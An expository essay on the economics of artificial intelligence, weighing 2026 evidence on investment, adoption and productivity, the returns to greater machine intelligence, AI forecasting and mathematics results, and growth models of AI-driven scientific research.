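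Coyle expects cheap machine thinking to shrink as a share of the economy, while value moves to human relationships and trust. She compares it to printing and electricity. A scribe in 1450 might have expected printing to become the main engine of the economy, but it now accounts for 0.5% of British GDP, and electricity generation for about 2%. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, they had to work less than half a second.

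Hulten's theorem supports part of this. With electricity at 2% of GDP, making it another 10% cheaper would add only about 0.2% to output. But an input can bring large gains as it gets cheaper, even if its share of GDP ends up small. Light became thousands of times cheaper, and people were far better off for it. The shrinking share is also the Baumol effect, which Korinek and colleagues' model already includes.

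Coyle's point about demand is harder to answer. The Anthropic Institute's model values work by 2024 spending on it and assumes that customers will want 30% more of roughly the same things. Growth at 15% a year would probably require products that nobody buys today, and neither Hulten's theorem nor the model can predict whether people will want them. The surge in new apps with almost no users is a small example of supply growing faster than demand.

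### Investment and adoption in late 2026

The economic effects of AI are easiest to see in investment. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) reports that the United States now spends about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centres and their equipment. *Financing the AI buildout* (Brookings, 2026) estimates that the boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032.

Much less of this shows up in GDP, because most of the equipment is imported. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate an economy without the boom. Assuming that imports account for 75% of the spending above its earlier trend, he estimated that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% if the rise in share prices is included. Federal Reserve staff put the import share at about half, according to *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a report by the Chinese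 news outlet 金融界. Neither of Furman's figures includes any productivity gains from the new data centres.

Furman also finds that private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Higher interest rates or many other factors could explain the fall. But if AI is drawing capital away from other uses, the total supply of capital may respond less readily than Korinek and colleagues assume, and their lower GDP figures would be the better estimates.

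Estimates of AI adoption differ by a factor of almost four. Census data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) show that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. A survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, summarised in the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, puts the figure at 69%. The two surveys used different questions and samples. Large firms are also more likely to adopt AI, so weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%.

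Most of this use is shallow. More than 40% of American workers use AI at work, but only about 10% use it every day, and firms use it relatively little in research and development, according to 金融界's report on the Federal Reserve paper. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at American firms, also found wide but shallow use. Measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If that pattern is general, forecasts based on cost savings cover only the less important part of AI's effect.

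### Whether productivity data can tell the forecasts apart

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity so far appears small. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the paper attributes this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Most of its analysis dates from June, but *Monetary Policy during Technological Transformation* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026), released in December, still describes TFP growth as close to its historical average.

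An effect of AI should appear first in the information sector. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows labour productivity there growing much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy. But Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compared broader groups of industries by their exposure to AI. The most exposed group had the fastest productivity growth, but the trends in all the groups had stayed fairly steady over time, so much of the lead may have nothing to do with AI.

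These data fit nearly every forecast. TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025, so if AI had already been adding Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year, everything else together would have added only about 0.1 points, which is hard to believe. But their figure is an average over ten years, and the gains could come late. In Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan's model, measured TFP falls at first because firms divert resources from production to training and reorganisation. Earlier technologies make this pattern plausible. Flat productivity is therefore only weak evidence against large gains later, though it doesn't support them either.

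The data can't yet distinguish between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios either, because the scenarios start from the same point and diverge mostly after 2027. The first real test should come between mid-2026 and mid-2027, when the assumed paths imply that AI will add about 0.1 percentage points to TFP growth in the modest scenario, 0.3 in the substantial one and 1.1 in the extreme one. Only the last would stand out from normal year-to-year variation. A more direct test is to measure the share of all work that AI does, which would rise from 1.4% in mid-2026 to about 1.9%, 2.8% or 4.5% a year later in the three scenarios, respectively.

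### What GDP misses

A large benefit from AI could also fail to appear in GDP. Statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. Suppose a translation agency uses AI to halve its prices and deliver twice as many pages. Its revenue is unchanged, so unless statisticians record the fall in price, they will report no growth. Soto and colleagues list this among several measurement problems. Another is that official figures often don't count firms' spending on reorganisation and training as investment, even though it creates something valuable. AI's contribution can also be included in the figures for the industries that use it without being identified as AI's.

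GDP leaves out much of AI's value to households. About half of American adults used AI outside work in 2025, mostly to look things up and to write. Someone who gets a usable answer from a free chatbot instead of paying an adviser $200 is better off, but GDP falls by $200 until they spend the money on something else.

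## Whether more intelligence keeps improving results

The forecasts in the previous section mostly treat AI as a cheaper way to do ordinary work, but many technologists expect AI to become far more capable than any person. How much that would add depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much results improve when the worker, human or AI, is more capable.

Adding more workers can have a different effect from adding better ones. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests between AI systems (bots) and a team of ten professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind because the weaker bots diluted the good forecasts. Adding 264 copies of the best bot instead would have done less harm, but it probably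 wouldn't have helped much because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Studies of people provide only weak evidence on whether more intelligence keeps improving results. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, cite a study in which cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises among the top 3% of earners. They also cite psychologist Lewis Terman's study of children with IQs above 140, many of whom went on to have only moderate success. Terman's study rejected two future Nobel prize winners because their tested IQs were too low. But pay and prizes also depend on luck and ambition, and differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the increases technologists envisage.

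Some of their other evidence doesn't concern abler workers. They point out that research has become less productive as the number of researchers has grown, but that concerns how many workers there are rather than how able they are. They also cite a Danish study in which chatbots saved workers about 3% of their time. The study measured the effect of giving people early chatbots, which is little evidence of what much better ones would do.

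### A ceiling on performance

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence, unlike height, can't increase without limit. He called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared becoming more intelligent to making a ball rounder, since a ball that is already very round can't get much rounder. The economist Noah Smith quotes him in a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion.

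A guessing game illustrates such a bound. Someone picks a number from 1 to 1,024 and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Guessing one number at a time takes about 500 questions on average, but halving the range with each question, which a child can learn to do, takes ten. Even a superintelligence can't average fewer than ten, because ten yes-or-no answers are just enough to distinguish 1,024 numbers.

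Chollet thinks the smartest people are close to the bound but not quite at it. Machines will also have greater speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of these benefits from tools. Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would just sound like a fairly smart person if the subject were where to have lunch, and that there may be no way to be much better at choosing lunch.

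Performance on every task may well have an upper limit, but people aren't necessarily near it. In chess, the best human players were far below what was possible. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor acknowledge this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, but they think chess is unusual. They argue that many areas that matter more have a high "irreducible error" because events are partly random, and that trained people already perform close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

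The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what irreducible error means. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the variance of the outcome plus the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If the true chance is 70%, someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster, who says 70%, has 0.21. Greater intelligence could therefore remove less than a twentieth of the first forecaster's expected error.

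However, the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a week of reading would reveal which of two equally likely situations holds, one where the event has a 90% chance and one where it has a 50% chance. A forecaster who does the reading has an expected score of 0.17. The reading improves the score four times as much as correcting the judgement did, by reducing the part of the error that looked irreducible.

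### Missing facts and chaotic systems

Often the necessary facts don't exist yet. Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, describes knowledge as sparse facts, with reasoning filling the gaps between them. Reasoning can fill those gaps very well in coding and mathematics. But most of what matters involves complex systems, where Sosin argues that a smarter reasoner "doesn't produce new facts", which someone has to obtain by measurement.

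Chaotic systems set a stricter limit, because small measurement errors grow exponentially and better reasoning can't replace precise measurements. Suppose the error in a prediction doubles every two days, and the prediction becomes useless once the error is about a thousand times its initial size. The prediction then lasts 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely adds another 20 days, and the next 20 days require another thousandfold improvement.

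But people don't always make good use of the facts they have. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s. It took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also observes that a few researchers make many of the major discoveries in biology, often repeatedly and often with little money. He takes this as evidence that a shortage of ingenuity limits progress in biology more than lengthy experiments do. The repeated successes could partly reflect reputation and access to good laboratories, but the CRISPR delay is harder to dismiss.

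### Physical inputs

Amodei suggests that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence" as they do the returns to labour or land. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and very capable AI will likewise be limited by other factors. His list of these includes the speed of the outside world (cells grow at their own pace), missing data, unpredictable systems, constraints from humans (clinical trials must follow legal rules), and physical laws.

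Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, an economist, turn this idea into a growth model. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording compares the idea to baseball, where an infinitely smart player would still miss some balls because their arms and legs can only move so fast.

The model divides the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers everything that people could do remotely, and the physical sector covers the rest, including surgery and classroom teaching. Machines and workers produce physical output, while AI and workers produce intelligence output. Workers can move freely between the sectors. AI replaces workers easily in the intelligence sector, but doubling both inputs there slightly less than doubles the sector's output. The CES function introduced earlier combines the two sectors' outputs into total output, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.6.

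Because σ is below 1, total output has a ceiling if physical capital and the number of workers stay fixed. The table shows what the model's equations give with Kording and Marinescu's baseline numbers once AI does all the intelligence work and all workers have moved to physical work.

| Work that AI can do, compared with the whole workforce | Output, compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 9 times | 5.8 times |
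| 90 times | 12.8 times |
| 900 times | 16.8 times |
| 9,000 times | 18.0 times |
| Unlimited | 18.4 times |

Returns to more AI almost disappear near the bottom of the table, which is what Kording and Marinescu mean by intelligence saturation. But by then the economy is eighteen times as large as it was without automation. The ceiling depends heavily on the weight of the physical sector. Kording and Marinescu set this weight at 0.2 because that value produces an interesting path for wages, and they also try values from 0.1 to 0.35. Across that range, the ceiling falls from about 49 times the economy's size without automation to about 8 times. The model therefore gives good reason to expect a ceiling, but little indication of how high it is.

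The value of σ is also uncertain, and Kording calls it the key parameter that nobody is measuring. Because nobody has measured how easily intelligence replaces physical output, Kording and Marinescu borrow an estimate of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital is more like a physical input and labour more like intelligence. The analogy seems weak to me, because much factory labour is physical. If σ were 1.33, as in one of their simulations, there would be no ceiling.

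### Finding ways round the limits

As in the simpler CES example, the ceiling rises in proportion to the inputs AI cannot supply. Much therefore depends on whether greater intelligence can expand the physical sector.

Amodei thinks more intelligence will gradually overcome many of the limits, though never physical laws. Scientists might develop laboratory methods to replace slow animal experiments, build instruments to collect missing data, or make clinical trials less burdensome. He therefore expects other factors to limit AI heavily at first and less over time.

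Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". One critic in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, which quotes this passage from a footnote, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair objection to the idea of a permanent limit, but Amodei's argument depends only on the weaker premise that removing a bottleneck takes much longer than working out how to remove it. For example, a superintelligent physicist might design a better particle accelerator in an afternoon, but people would still need years to build it.

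Kording and Marinescu's argument is harder to make for robots. They argue that physical capital improves slowly, and cite a fall in the average price of industrial robots from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. A reader of Kording's article replied that the main limit on robots may be their lack of intelligence, not their hardware. If so, better AI would let existing robots do many more jobs, and physical output would grow along with intelligence. The number of robots would still limit output, but the limit would be higher than one would expect from what robots can do today.

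Smith accepts that people may already be near the limit of individual intelligence, but thinks AI could still transform production in three ways that don't require greater intelligence.

The first is copying, since firms can manufacture AI workers but not people. When a reader raised the limits of this process, Smith replied in the comments on Noahpinion that there is an equilibrium level of capital, so in the long run each person works with more of it. This reasoning follows Solow and assumes that production still needs people. If AI and robots could replace them completely, the AK case would apply and the process need not stop at an equilibrium.

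Smith's second way concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but can't fully explain. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. According to Smith, nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small techniques spread across many employees. A rival could record its own workers with smart glasses and sensors, let AI suggest small changes to the process, and keep the ones that worked. This would depend more on attention to a vast amount of detail than on genius. One reader called the idea speculative. The rival would also have to test each change on real equipment, so the speed of the factory would limit how fast the process could improve.

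Finally, AI might exploit regularities too complex for people to grasp, which Smith calls "cloud laws". Linguists spent decades looking for simple rules behind human communication and made little progress, yet language models learned to communicate without anyone finding those rules. Smith suggests that economies, plasma or turbulent air might work the same way. If he is right, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with good tools could match AI, because people can only pass each other ideas simple enough to explain.

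The reader who doubted the idea about tacit knowledge was sceptical here too. Engineers already control many systems they don't fully understand, by measuring deviations and quickly correcting them with simple rules, and AI seems to have improved on this only marginally so far. Language may also be a special case, because people have written down an enormous amount of it, while few other complex systems have left such a detailed record.

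### Forecasting in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting can now be tested. At Metaculus, the best bots lost badly to professional forecasters until mid-2025 and then almost caught up. A score of zero in the table would mean a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
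| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to show that either side is better. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. In 2026, an AI won a season of the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

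Other evidence comes from ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report on the test, superforecasters led the best AI model, with a Brier score of 0.081 to its 0.101. The institute projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July, it announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably already caught up. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on prediction-platform questions, which often concern unusual events.

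Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are competing against predictions the superforecasters made in 2024. The objection has merit, because the institute has to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on later questions, and it admits that these estimates become less reliable over time. But the Metaculus contest uses a current human team and also finds the two sides level, so that result probably doesn't depend on the old data.

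Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people. That prediction has narrowly survived so far, since AI has only drawn level in the most direct comparison. The bots' scores can't show whether they have reached a ceiling. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that raw accuracy depends on how hard the questions are, so forecasters can only be measured against one another. Two equally good forecasters could both be close to the best possible performance or both far from it.

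Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined forecasters on ForecastBench who had been given a market's price for each question. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none reliably beat that price, which fits the idea of a ceiling on accuracy. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that combining market prices with forecasts from a less accurate AI system gave better results than the prices alone, so the prices evidently left out some useful information.

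Election forecasting, the example Narayanan and Kapoor chose, also shows some room for improvement. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's human forecasters had a better (lower) Brier score than the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races, 0.086 against 0.101. These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, but the forecasters also score better if the Republican wins. Sixteen races are too few to be strong evidence, and Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells its forecasts.

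AI seems to have caught up mainly by doing more research. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, says AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but he now sees judgement as less important than he used to. As in the earlier example, reading more can reduce an error that better judgement can't.

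AI can be valuable even if it only matches people and never surpasses them. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An equally accurate AI could answer questions that nobody would pay a human team to consider. However, decision makers often want to know what would happen if they took some action, and experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such conditional questions.

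### Mathematics and other work that can be checked

In mathematics, AI has done much more than match skilled people on routine problems. Smith's essay mentions an AI model that disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), an Anthropic mathematician announced in November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found while working with Claude. On the same day, someone else announced a proof of a more general version made without AI, so the result was within human ability. A few months earlier, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 at 5%.

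A mathematical problem already contains all the facts needed to solve it, and nothing about the answer is random. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find, which lets extra workers make up for a lack of ability. Suppose that an AI system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. With 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%, and a proof checker can pick out the correct one. A forecaster who makes 300 predictions about an election can't tell which is best until the votes are in. (If all 300 attempts at a proof start from the same mistaken idea, repetition won't help there either.)

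Theoretical physics falls in between. Other physicists can check a calculation, but they need experiments to tell whether a theory describes the world. Amodei notes that particle physicists have developed a wide range of theories and lack the data to choose between them. A more intelligent physicist might calculate much faster and invent better theories, but still have to wait for the next accelerator to test them.

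High returns to intelligence in mathematics don't guarantee high returns in the economy. Smith remarks that AI is solving famous problems while most people's lives have barely changed. Proving a theorem about prime numbers doesn't produce physical goods such as houses, and engineers and companies still have to turn even a useful theorem into a product.

### Training compute and economic value

Kording and Marinescu cite AI's scaling laws, under which performance rises less than proportionally with training compute, as one reason to expect diminishing returns. In their own model, though, the value of additional AI capital is the extra intelligence it provides multiplied by the extra output from each unit of intelligence. The scaling laws can't settle whether returns diminish, because the extra output from each unit can rise while the extra intelligence falls.

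This often happens in long jobs, where one mistake can ruin the result. Suppose a job has 100 steps, AI can't correct its own mistakes, and each tenfold increase in training compute halves its error rate.

| Training compute | Chance of error at each step | Jobs completed without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 13% |
| 100 | 1% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 78% |

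The error rate falls by fewer percentage points in each row than in the row before. But the share of jobs completed rises by 12 points, then 23, then 24, before the gain shrinks to 17. A developer looking only at the error rate would conclude too early that further training would bring little improvement.

Developers also pay for training once and can use the model many times. Suppose training costs $1 billion in the third row and $10 billion in the fourth, and a completed job is worth $100. The better model completes 24 more jobs out of every hundred, so each attempt is worth about $24 more on average. The extra $9 billion pays for itself after 375 million attempts, leaving aside the cost of running the model. A developer serving the whole world might be able to justify that expense, but a company with a few thousand customers could not.

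Physical bottlenecks can make this kind of improvement more valuable. Suppose that hospitals can test only 100 new drugs a year and that 10 of them work. Another million drug designs of the same quality would add nothing, because nobody could test them. An AI that designed better drugs could raise the number that work to 20, and then to 40, without any more trials. Once all 100 drugs worked, only more trials could increase the number.

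## AI as an input to scientific research

A drug's design is an idea, and ideas differ from other inputs because any number of people can use the same one at once. A million farmers can all sow a wheat variety that one breeder developed, but they can't all share one tractor. Economists call this property non-rivalry, and Paul Romer based a theory of growth on it in 1990.

In the production function $Y = AK^aL^{1-a}$, machines ($K$) and workers ($L$) each have diminishing returns, but output ($Y$) is proportional to $A$, which rises with new ideas. New ideas can therefore raise output without limit, even with a fixed number of machines and workers. Ten ideas that each improve productivity by 10% multiply output by 2.6 in an economy of any size.

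Researchers have no shortage of ideas to try. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) quotes Romer's example of a child's chemistry set. With 20 jars of chemicals, a child can make about a million mixtures, and with 60 jars about a billion billion. Almost all are useless, so growth depends on how fast research can find the useful ones.

### How research responds to more effort

Romer's model assumes that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number would double growth permanently. The semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995, is less generous. A common version is

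$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ allows for duplicated effort. If $\lambda$ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them work on the same problems. The exponent $\beta$ allows for ideas getting harder to find. If $\beta$ is above 0, the same effort produces slower growth as technology advances.

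In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) assume that $\lambda$ is 0.75 and, given that, set $\beta$ at 2.4 to fit American data since 1930. With these values, doubling research effort raises growth by 68% at first. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls back to its old rate, and the level of technology ends up only 24% higher than it would have been. A thousandfold increase in effort eventually raises it to about 8.7 times what it would have been.

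A one-time increase in research effort therefore has steeply diminishing returns, and technology can grow at a steady rate only if effort keeps growing. That rate is $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of effort, so effort that grows by 4% a year sustains technological growth of 1.25% a year. Human effort can't grow by 4% a year forever, because eventually everyone would be a researcher, but AI could keep research effort growing for much longer.

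### The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested Romer's assumption that research productivity, the rate of progress in a field divided by the number of researchers, stays constant. They usually measured the number of researchers as the number of college-educated men that research spending could have hired at average pay. For diseases, they counted publications instead.

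| Case | Measure of progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | TFP growth | Up 23-fold | Down 41-fold |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | Up 18-fold | Down 18-fold |
| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | Up 23-fold | Down 52-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Number approved | Up 9-fold | Down 5-fold |
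| Heart disease trials, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | Up 24-fold | Down 25-fold |

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* concludes that research productivity "falls in half every 13 years", a line Warsh quotes in *The great productivity stagnation*. Research effort must therefore double every 13 years just to keep growth constant. There are exceptions, such as cotton research, which became slightly more productive if work on pests and weeds is included.

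When returns diminish in one field, people open new ones, as they did in moving from steam to electricity to semiconductors. But the figure for the whole economy includes progress from every new field, and it still falls steeply.

The choice of measure is more debatable. Bloom and colleagues count each doubling of transistors per chip as the same amount of progress. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that absolute improvement per researcher, which has risen for chips, would be a more natural measure. Transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the period, so each researcher now adds more than 100,000 times as many transistors a year as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues' measure is the right one for asking whether steady growth can last, but they concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper.

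The 13-year figure is specific to a period in which research effort grew by about 4% a year. In the semi-endogenous equation, research productivity falls as knowledge accumulates, so AI that sped up discovery would also make productivity fall faster. Bloom and colleagues suspect that something like this has already happened in semiconductors, where so many people searched so hard that they quickly used up the easier ideas.

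### Whether growth, rather than ideas, became harder to find

Bloom and colleagues mostly infer the supply of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) measures ideas separately from growth by counting patents. Its data cover all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

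The paper finds that both patents and breakthrough patents per dollar of research spending rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its research spending typically obtained about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained about 39% more. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The part of firms' growth unrelated to their own patents declined, especially after 2002. Changes in regulation or competition could explain this decline, but the paper does not establish the cause.

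Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a company can split one invention into several patents. Fort and colleagues reply that if each patent now represented less invention, the link between patents and growth should have weakened. A harder problem is that much of an idea's value goes to other firms. If firms now learn less from each other's ideas, the loss would appear as a decline in growth unrelated to their own patents. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which would bring their results much closer to those of Bloom and colleagues.

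The dispute affects how much to expect from AI scientists. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by the Economic Innovation Group, where Goldschlag works, points out that if falling research productivity is the main constraint, growth needs more and better researchers. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, which sceptics often cite, is therefore also an argument for building AI scientists. If Fort and colleagues are right, many more ideas might leave the real obstacle in place. But their results suggest that the ideas would still help, because patents predict as much growth as they ever did.

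### Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research

So far $S$ has stood for all research effort, but AI may be able to do only part of the work. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory or company that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. (He and Charles Jones are different economists who wrote the automation model with Aghion.) In this model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, which σ measures. In his main case, σ is 0.5.

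About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in research, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks (σ) is 0.5, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the cost speeds up research by a factor of 1.5, and spending the saved money on the remaining human tasks adds another factor of 1.5. This estimate is generous to AI, because the non-labour third includes buildings, chemicals and microscopes. If AI performs only half of the non-labour tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

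Much larger gains require AI to take over tasks from people. The table gives the largest gains Jones's formula allows when machines are infinitely good at all the tasks they do.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Maximum speed of progress |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 75% | 36 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast, which requires machines to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do. In Jones's model, even millions of AIs in what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would fall short of that gain if most research tasks required physical work in a laboratory. They could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software, where nearly all the work is thinking.

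The evidence for strong bottlenecks comes partly from a study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated how contributions combine in hundreds of fields of science and invention and found a σ of about 0.5 in the typical field. The study compared people within teams, so it is indirect evidence about machines. Jones also notes that telescopes and microscopes are almost infinitely better than the naked eye, yet no science has sped up to match. But human judgement stayed scarce in those cases, as it did with faster computers, and AI might change that.

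Much smaller gains would still matter. Living standards rise about 15-fold in 150 years at the 1.8% annual productivity growth that Jones gives for the period since 1870, and almost 50-fold at 2.6%.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill, one of the three people betting against Moll and Ho, expects far more than this. He and Moorhouse think that AI able to match human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They calculate that this would require research effort to roughly double every year for a decade. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches that of humans, making it ten million times larger after a decade.

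They accept that research also needs laboratories and equipment. Their formula is a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive labour, roughly the share of research spending that pays for labour, and 0.3 on physical inputs. That choice sets σ at 1, and it accounts for most of their disagreement with Benjamin Jones. Suppose the laboratories stay fixed while cognitive labour increases:

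| Cognitive labour | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 25 times | 3.3 times |
| 1,000 times | 126 times | 3.3 times |
| 10 million times | 79,000 times | 3.3 times |

Suppose the thousandfold increase happened overnight and neither input grew afterwards. According to the semi-endogenous equation, the next ten years would bring roughly 84 years of progress at today's pace if σ is 1, and roughly 18 years if σ is 0.5. Progress still nearly doubles in speed in the pessimistic case, but no further increase in thinking would speed it up noticeably.

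If thinking became almost free, though, organisations could spend the money they saved on equipment, so laboratories would not stay fixed for long. At σ = 0.5, Jones's formula then gives an 11-fold rise in research effort instead of 3.3-fold, because the laboratories would more than triple. The 11-fold rise requires no increase in the total budget, but it would come only after people had built the new facilities, so the 3.3-fold figure better describes the first few years. A larger budget would raise research effort further.

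MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that physical limits would not prevent a century of progress in a decade, partly because overall progress depends on the average field rather than the slowest. Rapid advances in mathematics, computing and simulation could make up for a standstill in medicine. Jones disagrees, arguing that the slowest task holds back each field and that the fields that improve slowly then hold back the economy, as Baumol described. Jones has the better argument about growth in output, but MacAskill and Moorhouse also count scientific and intellectual advances, for which an average makes more sense.

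In a footnote, they also try a model in which researchers soon run out of work to do in parallel. A ten-millionfold rise in research effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear".

How much AIs doing research would duplicate each other's work is also uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study by Ekerdt and Wu that attributes about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers to later entrants being less able, since the most able people go into research first. Copies of an AI would not get less able as their number grew, but they might all pursue the same idea. A study of 41 million papers, which Agrawal and colleagues discuss, found that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers as those who don't, but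 that AI-assisted research covers about a 5% narrower range of topics. The threefold difference probably overstates AI's effect, because productive scientists may be more likely to adopt it.

### Which stages of research gain most

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages, and their main example is the search for a new medicine. A team chooses a question, such as how to block a faulty protein. It then forms an idea about what kind of molecule might block it, designs specific molecules, and tests them.

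AI has shown the most potential in design, for example in AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, gives three conditions for a problem to suit AI: a vast number of possible combinations, a clear measure of success, and plenty of data or a good simulator. Molecular design often meets all three, but choosing a research question rarely does, because nobody has a large dataset of questions labelled by how much they turned out to matter. Agrawal and colleagues expect that choosing questions will require human judgement for at least a decade or so, but AI's rapid progress in mathematics has made that assumption less safe.

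AI is more useful as a research input in some fields than in others. In biology, it has abundant data to learn from and an enormous number of molecules to search. Theoretical physics has few unexplained observations, so AI has less to learn from when it looks for a new law of nature. In materials science, AI can propose new compounds much faster than chemists can make them, so synthesis becomes the slow stage.

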